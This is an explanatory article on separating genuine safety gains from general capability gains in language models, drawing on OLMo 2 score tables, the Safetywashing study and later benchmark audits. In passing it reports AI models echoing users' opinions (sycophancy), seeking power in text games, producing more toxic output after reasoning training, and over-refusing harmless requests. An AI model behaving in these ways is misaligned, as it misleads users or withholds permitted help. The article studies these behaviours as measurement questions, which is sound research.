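# Controlling for general capability when attributing safety changes across model sizes

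## What does it mean to say that a safety gain is only a capability gain?

Developers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for safety (for example, whether they repeat falsehoods or help with crimes) and for general ability in subjects such as mathematics and law. Models that do well on ability tests often do well on safety tests too, so a higher safety score may only reflect greater general ability. Researchers can check this statistically by controlling for general capability, which means estimating how much of a change in a safety score remains after subtracting the part expected from the change in ability.

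*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a small example. In the last stage of training, the institute rewarded its OLMo 2 models for solving mathematics problems correctly and for following instructions that a program can check. During this stage, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Its score also rose from 35.2 to 39.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 67.9 to 68.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the institute's next family gained about three points in the same stage on each of MATH, MMLU and an average of safety tests.

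The training may have made these models more truthful and careful, or it may only have made them better at tests, including safety tests.

### The models

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training as repeatedly adjusting these strengths whenever the model makes a mistake. Each strength is called a weight, or parameter, and a model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters.

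The first and longest stage of training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has no particular habit of answering questions. Later stages turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which responds to requests. For these later stages, OLMo 2 follows the recipe in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The model first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other (here by direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally goes through reinforcement learning.

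In that final stage the model writes out its working and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known solution. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) explains that this rule suits mathematics because its solutions are unambiguous. Training then makes the kind of working that earned a reward more likely. In one common version, the model attempts each problem several times and the algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, so a correct answer to a problem the model usually fails counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. Lambert and colleagues named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "reasoning RL" is a shorter name for it when the aim is better reasoning. The reward for a mathematics problem contains no term for honesty or harm. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far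 faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through this kind of reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to find a leading model without it for comparison.

A size ladder is a series of models from one family that differ mainly in parameter count, and each size is a rung. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applied a single reasoning-RL recipe to the Qwen2.5 family at seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, in base and instruction-tuned versions, with three repetitions of each configuration. The models share an architecture, so parameter count was the only variable in the analysis of scale. Performance on mathematics improved at every size. Performance on code and science questions improved only marginally, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. None of the benchmarks measured a safety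 property, so the study can't show whether safety changed along with these capabilities.

### The scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's responses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. They point out that a safety benchmark involves a judgement about what would be harmful, whereas a capability benchmark measures how well a model performs a task.

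A safety score is a model's result on a safety benchmark, expressed so that a higher score means a safer model. A capability score is one number that summarises a model's results on several general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used a capability score to examine which safety benchmarks merely follow capability. The title means presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

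OLMo 2 comes in four sizes, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports scores for each immediately before and after reinforcement learning. The last column gives the average score on several safety tests.

| Size | MMLU | MATH | TruthfulQA | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 39.9 → 40.0 | 14.1 → 20.7 | 46.4 → 48.7 | 89.9 → 87.6 |
| 7B | 60.8 → 61.3 | 30.3 → 32.5 | 56.0 → 56.5 | 93.7 → 93.3 |
| 13B | 67.9 → 68.5 | 35.2 → 39.2 | 63.9 → 64.3 | 90.3 → 89.7 |
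| 32B | 78.0 → 77.3 | 46.8 → 49.7 | 73.5 → 73.2 | 91.9 → 85.9 |

In the "before" figures, the correlation between MMLU and TruthfulQA across these four models is 0.98. MMLU stands in here for a proper capability score. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear tendency) to 1 (they rise in a straight line). The 0.98 should be read with caution, because four points are few and almost any two quantities that grow with model size will correlate.

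A regression line is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between it and the points. Here it rises by about 0.7 TruthfulQA points for every MMLU point. A residual is a model's actual score minus the score on the line. For the 7B model, the line gives 59.4 and the actual score was 56.0, so the residual is −3.4. This means the model is less truthful on this test than expected from its MMLU score.

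### Where a change in safety can come from

Model size is an obvious possible explanation for a safety gain. Before reinforcement learning, the 32B model scores 27 points higher on TruthfulQA than the 1B model. But larger models don't always score higher. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that larger models did worse when TruthfulQA was new, with a 6-billion-parameter model 17% less truthful than a 125-million-parameter one. The test's designers wanted to catch models that mimic human falsehoods, and larger models can be better at mimicking them.

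Size also differs from general capability, though the two rise together on a ladder of model sizes. The 7B reasoning model in *Olmo 3* scores 77.8 on MMLU, slightly above the 77.3 of the finished 32B model in the older family, but the test settings differ somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from later training and extra computation during use, rather than from size alone.

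Capability can raise a safety score without making anyone safer. A model that does not know the true answer to a question is unlikely to choose it over a popular myth. A model may also fail a safety test because it cannot write a sensible reply. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, after which some of them responded to dangerous requests with a single character. The automatic judge marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. As one 4B model's output became less coherent, its measured harmfulness rose. In such a case, a gain in competence would improve the safety score.

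Greater capability can also make a model less safe. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety judgement than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because GPT-5 could give real help with designing a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

Finally, the training may change behaviour directly, through the examples it contains, what it rewards, or the habits it leaves uncorrected. The safety column of the table looks like an example. Before reinforcement learning, the safety average hardly varies with capability, so the small changes in MMLU and MATH at 32B each predict almost no change in safety. Yet the safety average fell by 6 points. Reinforcement learning can also raise it. *Olmo 3* extended this stage for a 32B reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300. The safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while MMLU gained one point and MATH a tenth of a point (harder mathematics and instruction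 following improved more). General knowledge is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly 15 points, but the reward covered several domains, so it is unclear which part of the training produced it.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned ones and found a similar separation. Mathematics scores rose across the study, but under a neutral prompt the models trained by reinforcement learning had an average toxicity score of 31.4%, compared with 17.7% for the instruction-tuned baseline.

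### Why a ladder helps

When a finished model with reasoning training is less safe than one without it, the two may differ in many ways besides reasoning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports such a case in the 7B Olmo 3 models. After supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning branch had an unsafe rate (the share of responses that give real help with a harmful request) of 8.9% on one benchmark, against 3.0% for the ordinary instruction-tuned branch. But the two branches had learned from different data with different objectives, so the paper does not attribute the gap to reasoning.

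Models of several sizes trained with one recipe allow a better test, because each model can be compared before and after reasoning RL. The parameter count is the same in both versions, so size cannot explain the difference between them. The models before RL show how the safety score usually changes with capability. This relationship can then be used to test whether the safety change at each size is larger or smaller than the change in capability would predict.

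The 13B model's MMLU score rose by 0.6 points. At 0.7 TruthfulQA points per MMLU point, that predicts a TruthfulQA gain of 0.4 points, which matches the actual gain. By this estimate, reinforcement learning did not improve truthfulness beyond what general capability explains, though these changes are too small to support a conclusion.

The 1B model is more instructive because the apparent effect of training on truthfulness depends on which benchmark is used to measure capability. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 2.3 points while MMLU barely moved, so MMLU leaves nearly the whole gain unexplained, and one might credit the training with it. But the MATH score rose by 6.6 points, and the corresponding line for MATH predicts a TruthfulQA gain of about 5.5 points, over 3 points more than the model achieved. By that measure, the training seems to have harmed truthfulness. This is a strong reason to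 build a capability score from several benchmarks, and to be cautious where reasoning RL has improved mathematics and little else.

The other advantage of a ladder is that it repeats the comparison at several model sizes. A single pair may reflect an accident of one training run, while a remainder of the same sign at every size is harder to dismiss. The OLMo 2 ladder is not quite ideal for this, because the institute used one reinforcement-learning algorithm at 7B and 13B and another at 1B and 32B, and gave the 13B model two additional rounds.

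### Two claims that sound alike

"The model is safer" is a claim about the model, so it is true if the benchmark is sound and the score has really risen, even when the whole rise comes from capability. A model that repeats fewer myths only because it knows more is still safer in that respect. Someone choosing between two versions of a chatbot for a hospital may reasonably want to know only which one is safer, without needing to know why.

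The claim that a training method made a model safer beyond making it more capable requires a comparison with the safety improvement that the same gain in capability would ordinarily bring. The distinction matters to a laboratory deciding whether reasoning RL belongs in its safety programme, or to a regulator who hears such training described as a safety measure. If the safety gain is only a capability gain, a larger model or better data might have produced it just as well, along with whatever new dangers the added capability brings. The question is still disputed, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines it for agents, which use tools as well as answer questions.

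Either claim can be true when the other is false. When capability is measured with MATH, the 1B model became more truthful, but less so than its improvement in mathematics would predict. A model could also lose points on a safety test, but fewer than its drop in capability would predict. Controlling for capability is necessary to test the claim about the training, but not the claim about the model, which is not refuted if the safety change left after controlling is small or negative.

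## How closely do safety benchmarks follow general capability?

Across the four OLMo 2 models, scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.98, but four models from one family are thin evidence. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, made the same kind of comparison for dozens of safety benchmarks over 26 chat models from several developers. Around half of the benchmarks followed general capability closely. The paper appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and later audits build on it, including the one of agent benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*

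Ren and colleagues argue that improvements in safety and capability are harder to tell apart in AI than improvements in security and speed are in ordinary computing, because a more capable model causes fewer accidents but can also do more harm in the wrong hands. They wanted to know which safety scores a developer could raise just by training a bigger model.

All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. They include Llama 2 and 3, Qwen1.5, Mixtral and Falcon, and none had gone through reasoning RL. The results therefore describe how safety scores moved with capability before that kind of training became common, and can't show its effects.

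### From a table of scores to a capability score

The method starts with a table with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MedQA (medical exam questions) and several tests of common sense. Ten points may be a large difference on one test and a small one on another, so they standardised each column to mean 0 and variance 1 by subtracting the column's mean from every score and dividing by its standard deviation.

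Each model is now a point in a space of twelve dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points spread out most, called the first principal component. This direction amounts to a list of twelve weights, and a model's capability score is the weighted sum of its standardised scores:

capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j. The weights maximise the variance of the resulting scores, subject to the constraint that their squares add up to 1. Without this constraint, scaling up the weights would increase the variance without limit.

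With only two benchmarks, the capability score can be calculated by hand. Before reinforcement learning, the OLMo 2 models scored 39.9, 60.8, 67.9 and 78.0 on MMLU and 14.1, 30.3, 35.2 and 46.8 on MATH. Two standardised columns that rise together always get equal weights, here 1/√2 each, so the four capability scores are −2.15, −0.12, 0.53 and 1.74. Zero is the average of these four models, so a score is meaningful only within this set.

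With twelve benchmarks, those that correlate most strongly with the others get more weight. A simple average would probably have worked nearly as well. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the findings on an online forum. When a reader there asked why they hadn't just averaged the benchmarks, adamk replied that the results would probably look very similar.

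The first component captured 70.8% of the variance across the twelve benchmarks in the 26 chat models, and 78.3% in a separate set of 27 base models. A single number can therefore summarize most of the variation in benchmark scores. MATH fits worst in the chat models, with a 61.5% correlation with the capability score, while the other eleven benchmarks lie between 80% and 90%. MATH's weaker correlation matters for reasoning RL, which tends to improve mathematics first, and is one reason to consider other measures of capability.

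Capability scores also don't always rise with model size. Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, close to the 1.21 of Llama-2 70B Chat, a model nearly nine times as large. Even within the Qwen1.5 family, the 32B chat model scored slightly higher than the 72B one.

### From capability scores to correlations

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores. This correlation compares ranks, so it equals 1 if the two scores put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The four OLMo 2 models rank in the same order on TruthfulQA as on capability, so the correlation is 1. On the average of safety tests, their ranks from least to most capable model are 1, 4, 2 and 3, so the correlation is 0.4. The paper gives correlations as percentages, so 81.2% means 0.812.

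Every safety score is expressed so that higher means safer. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the score is the share of attacks that failed. On a test of hazardous knowledge, a model that answers more questions correctly gets a lower safety score. A positive correlation between capability and safety scores therefore means that more capable models look safer on the benchmark, and a negative correlation means that they look less safe.

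They repeated the analysis with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and obtained figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Where developers had not published the number, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would come to about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Compute has the advantage of not depending on anyone's choice of capability benchmarks, but it is hardly an independent measure, since its correlation with the capability score was 96.5% among base models.

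Ren and colleagues give two comparisons for judging whether a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability is high. The math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark in that range follows general capability about as closely as capability tests follow one another. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low.

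### Which scores follow capability

The table gives the main results for chat models.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading long passages | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Inference from tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
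| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Bias in ambiguous situations | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by a model | HarmBench | −42.8% | −22.5% |
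| Conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous chemical knowledge | WMDP | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Lacking hazardous cyber knowledge | WMDP | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Some of the entries at the top may not look like safety tests. Researchers use GPQA and QuALITY to study scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena rate how well answers please people (or a model that imitates their judgement), which laboratories often describe as alignment. Ren and colleagues conclude that all four mostly measure general capability. This is hard to dispute for GPQA and QuALITY, since they are essentially exams.

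Correlations "below 40%" include both weak correlations and strong negative ones. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks is only weakly correlated with capability (−31.4%), while hazardous biological knowledge has one of the strongest correlations in the table (−87.5%). The negative correlation is expected, because WMDP is a multiple-choice knowledge test scored so that fewer correct answers give a higher safety score. The paper says that such tests are not prone to safetywashing, which is right in the sense that nobody can raise the score by making a model more capable. But the measured property is still related to capability, so a model that becomes more capable and keeps the same safety score on a test like WMDP or Sycophancy has done better than expected.

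The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around −31.4% runs from about −63% to +10%, so this result is compatible with no relation. The interval for TruthfulQA's 81.2% runs from about 60% to 90%. The true intervals are probably wider, since eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen1.5 and resemble one another.

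### Knowledge and propensity

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern moral behaviour, but their correlations with general capability have opposite signs. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what people consider right or wrong in everyday situations. In MACHIAVELLI, the model plays choose-your-own-adventure games and is scored on whether it seeks power or harms others. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests knowledge and MACHIAVELLI tests a propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it knows or can do. The Sycophancy test, on which more capable models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, also measures a propensity.

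The paper warns against using this distinction to sort benchmarks without testing any models. For most areas of research, it lists plausible arguments on both sides and then shows that they predict the correlations poorly. For example, one might argue that a truly intelligent system would not fall for crude tricks, so robustness to attack should come with capability. One might answer that intelligent people still see optical illusions. Among the benchmarks for adversarial robustness, ANLI, which consists of examples that fooled older models, has a correlation of 81.5% with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks does not rise with capability.

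Parts of the same benchmark can differ widely in how closely they follow general capability. Within ETHICS, the part on duties and obligations had a correlation with capability of only 38.8%, while the part on utilitarian comparisons had 75.0%. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of −37.3% when the passage leaves the answer open and 76.8% when the passage settles it, because the second version in effect tests reading comprehension. BBQ's designers included that version for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models. The scoring rule can also change the correlation. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation was 32.8% for truthfulness alone and 72.9% when answers also had to be informative, since a model could then no longer score well by declining to comment.

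So the distinction between knowledge and propensity is useful for guessing why a correlation came out as it did, but it is a poor way to predict the next benchmark's result.

### Two measures of calibration

Calibration shows most clearly how general capability gets into a safety score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration is a safety property because users need to know when not to trust an answer. Two common measures are the Brier score and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, and lower values are better for both.

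Take the confidence c that a model assigns to its chosen answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average of (y − c)². Now let a(c) be the share of right answers among those the model gave with confidence c. One can write y − c as (y − a(c)) + (a(c) − c) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because y equals a(c) on average among answers of the same confidence. The average of (y − a(c))² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, a(c)(1 − a(c)). That leaves:

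Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

The first part is the calibration term, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part is the refinement term, which shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100% and does not include the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is a calibration term of 0 plus a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Another model always states 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, with a calibration term of 0.09² = 0.0081, but its refinement term is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives a Brier score of about 0.098. Lower scores are better, so using the Brier score to measure calibration would rank the overconfident model far ahead because it is more accurate.

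The measurements agree with the algebra. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between MMLU accuracy and the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better), against 20.1% for the RMS calibration error. In image-recognition models, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. The RMS error's correlation with accuracy is not always low, though. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it was 47.9%, above the paper's limit for a low correlation, but it fell to −7.0% after the researchers rescaled the models' confidences.

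The Brier score is a reasonable way to compare two calibration techniques on the same model, since a technique that doesn't change the answers doesn't change accuracy. The score is misleading when used to compare different models. Ren and colleagues have little faith in norms that would limit it to the first use, because early work on image recognition under blur and noise used metrics that controlled for general ability, and later work dropped them. They prefer benchmarks that capability cannot raise, such as the RMS error. That is sound advice when a score has a refinement term that can be removed. TruthfulQA has no such term, and for scores of that kind researchers have to estimate the part due to capability from other models.

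### Released models differ in more than capability

In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader called shash42 raised the most damaging objection to the method. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have probably also had more safety training. A correlation between capability and safety might then come mostly from this trend and be weak evidence about the benchmark. The correlation would also be easy to manipulate, since choosing more models with special safety training could lower it.

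In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show a causal link and may not hold for later models. They depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. He defended them as a practical starting point for guessing which problems will persist as models grow, but said the method makes most sense among models built with the same mix of techniques, or even from the same family. This last point is a considerable concession, since the published figures pool models from many developers, and it supports using a size ladder.

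The paper's appendix allows a partial test of the objection because it includes results for base models, which have not been through the later stages in which developers do most of their safety training. If that training produced the correlations with general capability, they should be absent in base models, but they are 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 70.3% for ETHICS, so safety training can't be the main explanation for either benchmark.

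The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks is −79.2% among base models but −31.4% among chat models. For undisguised harmful requests, the figures are −65.5% and −18.2%. Base models have not learned to refuse, so presumably the more capable ones just give better help. Developers then train their chat models to refuse, some more thoroughly than others, and the correlation largely disappears. The weak correlation for jailbreaks among chat models thus reflects how developers trained these particular models, much as shash42 suspected.

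The same reader predicted that hazardous-knowledge tests would change too, once developers worked to reduce the risk of weapons. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) now provides an example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a highly capable model scores as if it lacked the knowledge. If enough developers train their models to refuse such questions, the correlation of −87.5% will weaken or even change sign, although the models will know as much as before.

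Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation does not show how much the safety score changes. A benchmark could rank models in perfect order of capability even if they all scored between 70 and 71. Developers could not advertise much improvement on such a benchmark, and a good safety method might easily have a larger effect than all of the scaling. The size of the change is given by the slope, the number of points the safety score gains for each point of capability. In response, adamk said that they had chosen correlations mainly to have one standard measure across benchmarks. Judging a particular change in training requires the slope, because without it one cannot say how large a gain to expect.

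### Do gains that come through capability count as progress?

If a model that repeats fewer myths is safer in that respect, whatever the cause, the gain should probably count as progress.

Ren and colleagues do not deny the improvement, but they argue for differential progress, meaning technical work that improves safety more than it improves everything else. Companies will raise capability anyway for commercial reasons, so a property that rises with it needs no special effort from safety researchers. Rising capability also brings hazards, as the WMDP results show, so a higher TruthfulQA score does not mean that overall risk has fallen. Researchers should therefore work on problems that scale will not fix. In their forum post, adamk and colleagues add that the safety budget may be small when AI systems begin to automate AI research, and that it would be a pity to spend it on goals roughly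 equivalent to making models more intelligent.

The paper therefore recommends that designers of a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and look for properties with a low correlation, and that developers not claim to have improved safety unless they have made differential progress.

Some people doubt that safety work can be separated from capability work at all. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a forum essay, argues that advances in safety almost always speed up AI development as well. *Alignment and capabilities*, a question on the same forum, gives examples. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate between AI systems as a safety method in 2018, and in their experiment it also made image classification more accurate. Training on human feedback began as an alignment technique and seems to have made models much more useful. These examples are fair, but a method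 that improves both may still improve safety by more than the capability gain would predict, so they do not refute the case for measuring how closely safety follows capability.

Ren and colleagues' answer has another weakness. They take a high correlation as a sign that scale will fix a problem, yet the correlation may exist only because of safety research. They themselves write that a good safety technique can tie a safety property to scale, so that later and larger models improve on it automatically, and they count this as success. In that case, scale will keep fixing the problem only as long as everyone keeps using the present training recipe. TruthfulQA may be a mild example, since its correlation is higher and its slope steeper in chat models than in base models. A laboratory that concluded that scale alone improves truthfulness, and dropped the training that had tied the two together,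 might lose part of the benefit.

A high correlation between a benchmark and general capability also doesn't show that a particular training method improves scores only by raising capability. Squaring TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.812 gives 0.66, so capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the models' ranks, and other causes account for the remaining third. A training method's effect could fall entirely within that third. Testing this requires comparing the model's score with the score expected at its level of capability.

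The argument about differential progress is mainly about how to spend research money, but it is also a good reason to be sceptical when a company presents a larger model as a safety achievement.

### What a low correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues say explicitly that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would correlate with neither capability nor safety. Ordinary measurement error also limits how strongly a benchmark's scores can correlate with anything.

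A safety benchmark can also partly measure something other than safety. A model that refuses every request gets full marks for refusing harmful ones. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal, which tests whether a model turns down harmless requests (the average correlation was −0.42). Refusal benchmarks therefore partly measure general caution. Yu and colleagues add that the link between scores and actual harm is often not established. For example, halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 81% cover only known risks with prepared prompts, so even a perfect result would leave many failures untested.

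### Newer models

Ren and colleagues advised researchers to measure the correlations again as safety training techniques change. Desai and colleagues made the broadest new measurement, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and keeping the 48 benchmarks that ranked the models reliably. They asked whether benchmarks said to test the same thing agree with one another, and whether they agree less with benchmarks said to test something else.

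Tests of knowledge correlated about as strongly with tests of reasoning as with one another, which is consistent with a single capability score. Safety benchmarks were less consistent, even when they were meant to test the same property. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many correlations between pairs of benchmarks were near zero or negative. The scoring method influenced results more than the topic did, as benchmarks on which a language model judges free-form answers gave more similar results than benchmarks on the same topic.

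The study partly confirms the older result on the link with capability. When the sign is ignored, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety properties, but the average difference was only 0.04. The clearest case is again BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. Its accuracy score is closer to reasoning tests than to other tests of bias. TruthfulQA no longer appears among the safety tests because Desai and colleagues followed an existing classification that lists it under knowledge.

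They also split the models at October 2024 and analysed each half separately. The influence of capability on the four groups of safety tests was 0.04 in the older half and 0.06 in the newer one, so the pattern does not come from old, weak models alone. But these comparisons do not first remove general capability from the scores, a step that Desai and colleagues leave to future work. At least five of the 53 models are reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, but the set contains no matched versions without reasoning RL, so it cannot show whether that training changed their safety more than their capability.

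## How should general capability be measured?

The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 2.3 points on TruthfulQA. Whether this is more than its capability predicts depends on how capability is defined. The table adds two measures to the earlier comparison of MMLU and MATH. Each prediction comes from a straight line fitted to the four OLMo 2 models before reinforcement learning. The last column shows the capability-adjusted change, which is the 2.3-point gain minus the prediction.

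| Measure of capability | Predicted gain in TruthfulQA | Capability-adjusted change |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | +2.2 |
| MMLU and MATH combined | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| MATH | 5.5 | −3.2 |

The changes are small, but the result changes sign with the measure, and nothing in the TruthfulQA scores themselves shows which measure to use.

### Parameters and compute

Developers of open models publish the parameter count, and training on test questions doesn't inflate it. However, it can't measure capability gains at a fixed model size, such as those from reinforcement learning.

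Parameter count is also a rough guide to ability across families. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed how 4,395 models from a public leaderboard scored on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier models had done no better than the average person. A curve fitted to parameter count explained 52% of the variance in scores on the most predictable task and 12% on the least.

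Training compute also takes account of how much text a model has learned from, and within a family it works well. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 base models from 21 families and extracted principal components from their benchmark scores. Within a family, the first component rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

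capability of model m ≈ θ_f × log(compute of m) + ν_f

Here f is the model's family. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability, and the line explains more than 90% of the variance within a family. θ and ν differ between families, so the same compute yields more capability in some families than in others. To compare models across families, Ruan and colleagues estimate how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match each model's capability.

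Compute is therefore a reasonable measure for models on one size ladder but a poor one for a mixed collection. It still does not solve the problem of reasoning RL, because the line describes the effect of an extra operation in ordinary pretraining, and an operation used to train on mathematics problems may have a quite different effect. For many proprietary models, such as GPT-4, nobody outside the company knows the training compute.

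### One benchmark or many

A single benchmark measures performance directly, and readers know what is in it, but it covers only some subjects and has its own quirks of wording and format. Averaging several benchmarks reduces the effect of those quirks, though it treats a point on an easy test as equal to a point on a hard one, and the tests with the widest spread of scores influence the average most. The first principal component of standardised scores removes the effect of spread, but its weights depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

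That table also affects how much a single number can summarise. The first component captured 71% of the variance in Ren and colleagues' chat models and nearly 80% in Ruan and colleagues' base models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed benchmarks created since 2023 in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found that the first component captured only about half. A weaker second component contrasted tasks in which the model acts as an agent with tasks in vision and mathematics. The title refers to the five models that scored highest on this second component, which were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

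Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Ruan and colleagues kept three components, which together captured about 97% of the variance. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. They then used the components to predict harder tasks, with what they call an observational scaling law:

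log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Here p is the expected score on the harder task, the S terms are a model's three components, and the researchers estimate the β terms and α from existing models. The name comes from their observing finished models rather than training their own. Using the 47 models with the least compute, they predicted the results of the other 30 much more accurately than they could from compute alone. They used a similar method to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models. This is good evidence that scores on ordinary benchmarks contain information about capability that compute does not.

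Ruan and colleagues include TruthfulQA in their capability score. Anyone studying safety should remove it, because adjusting a TruthfulQA result by this score would partly subtract the result from itself. Ruan and colleagues avoided the same problem elsewhere by dropping GSM8K before predicting performance on arithmetic.

### Item-response models

Examiners developed item response theory to compare students who had sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the exams together, on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea to language models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

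expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

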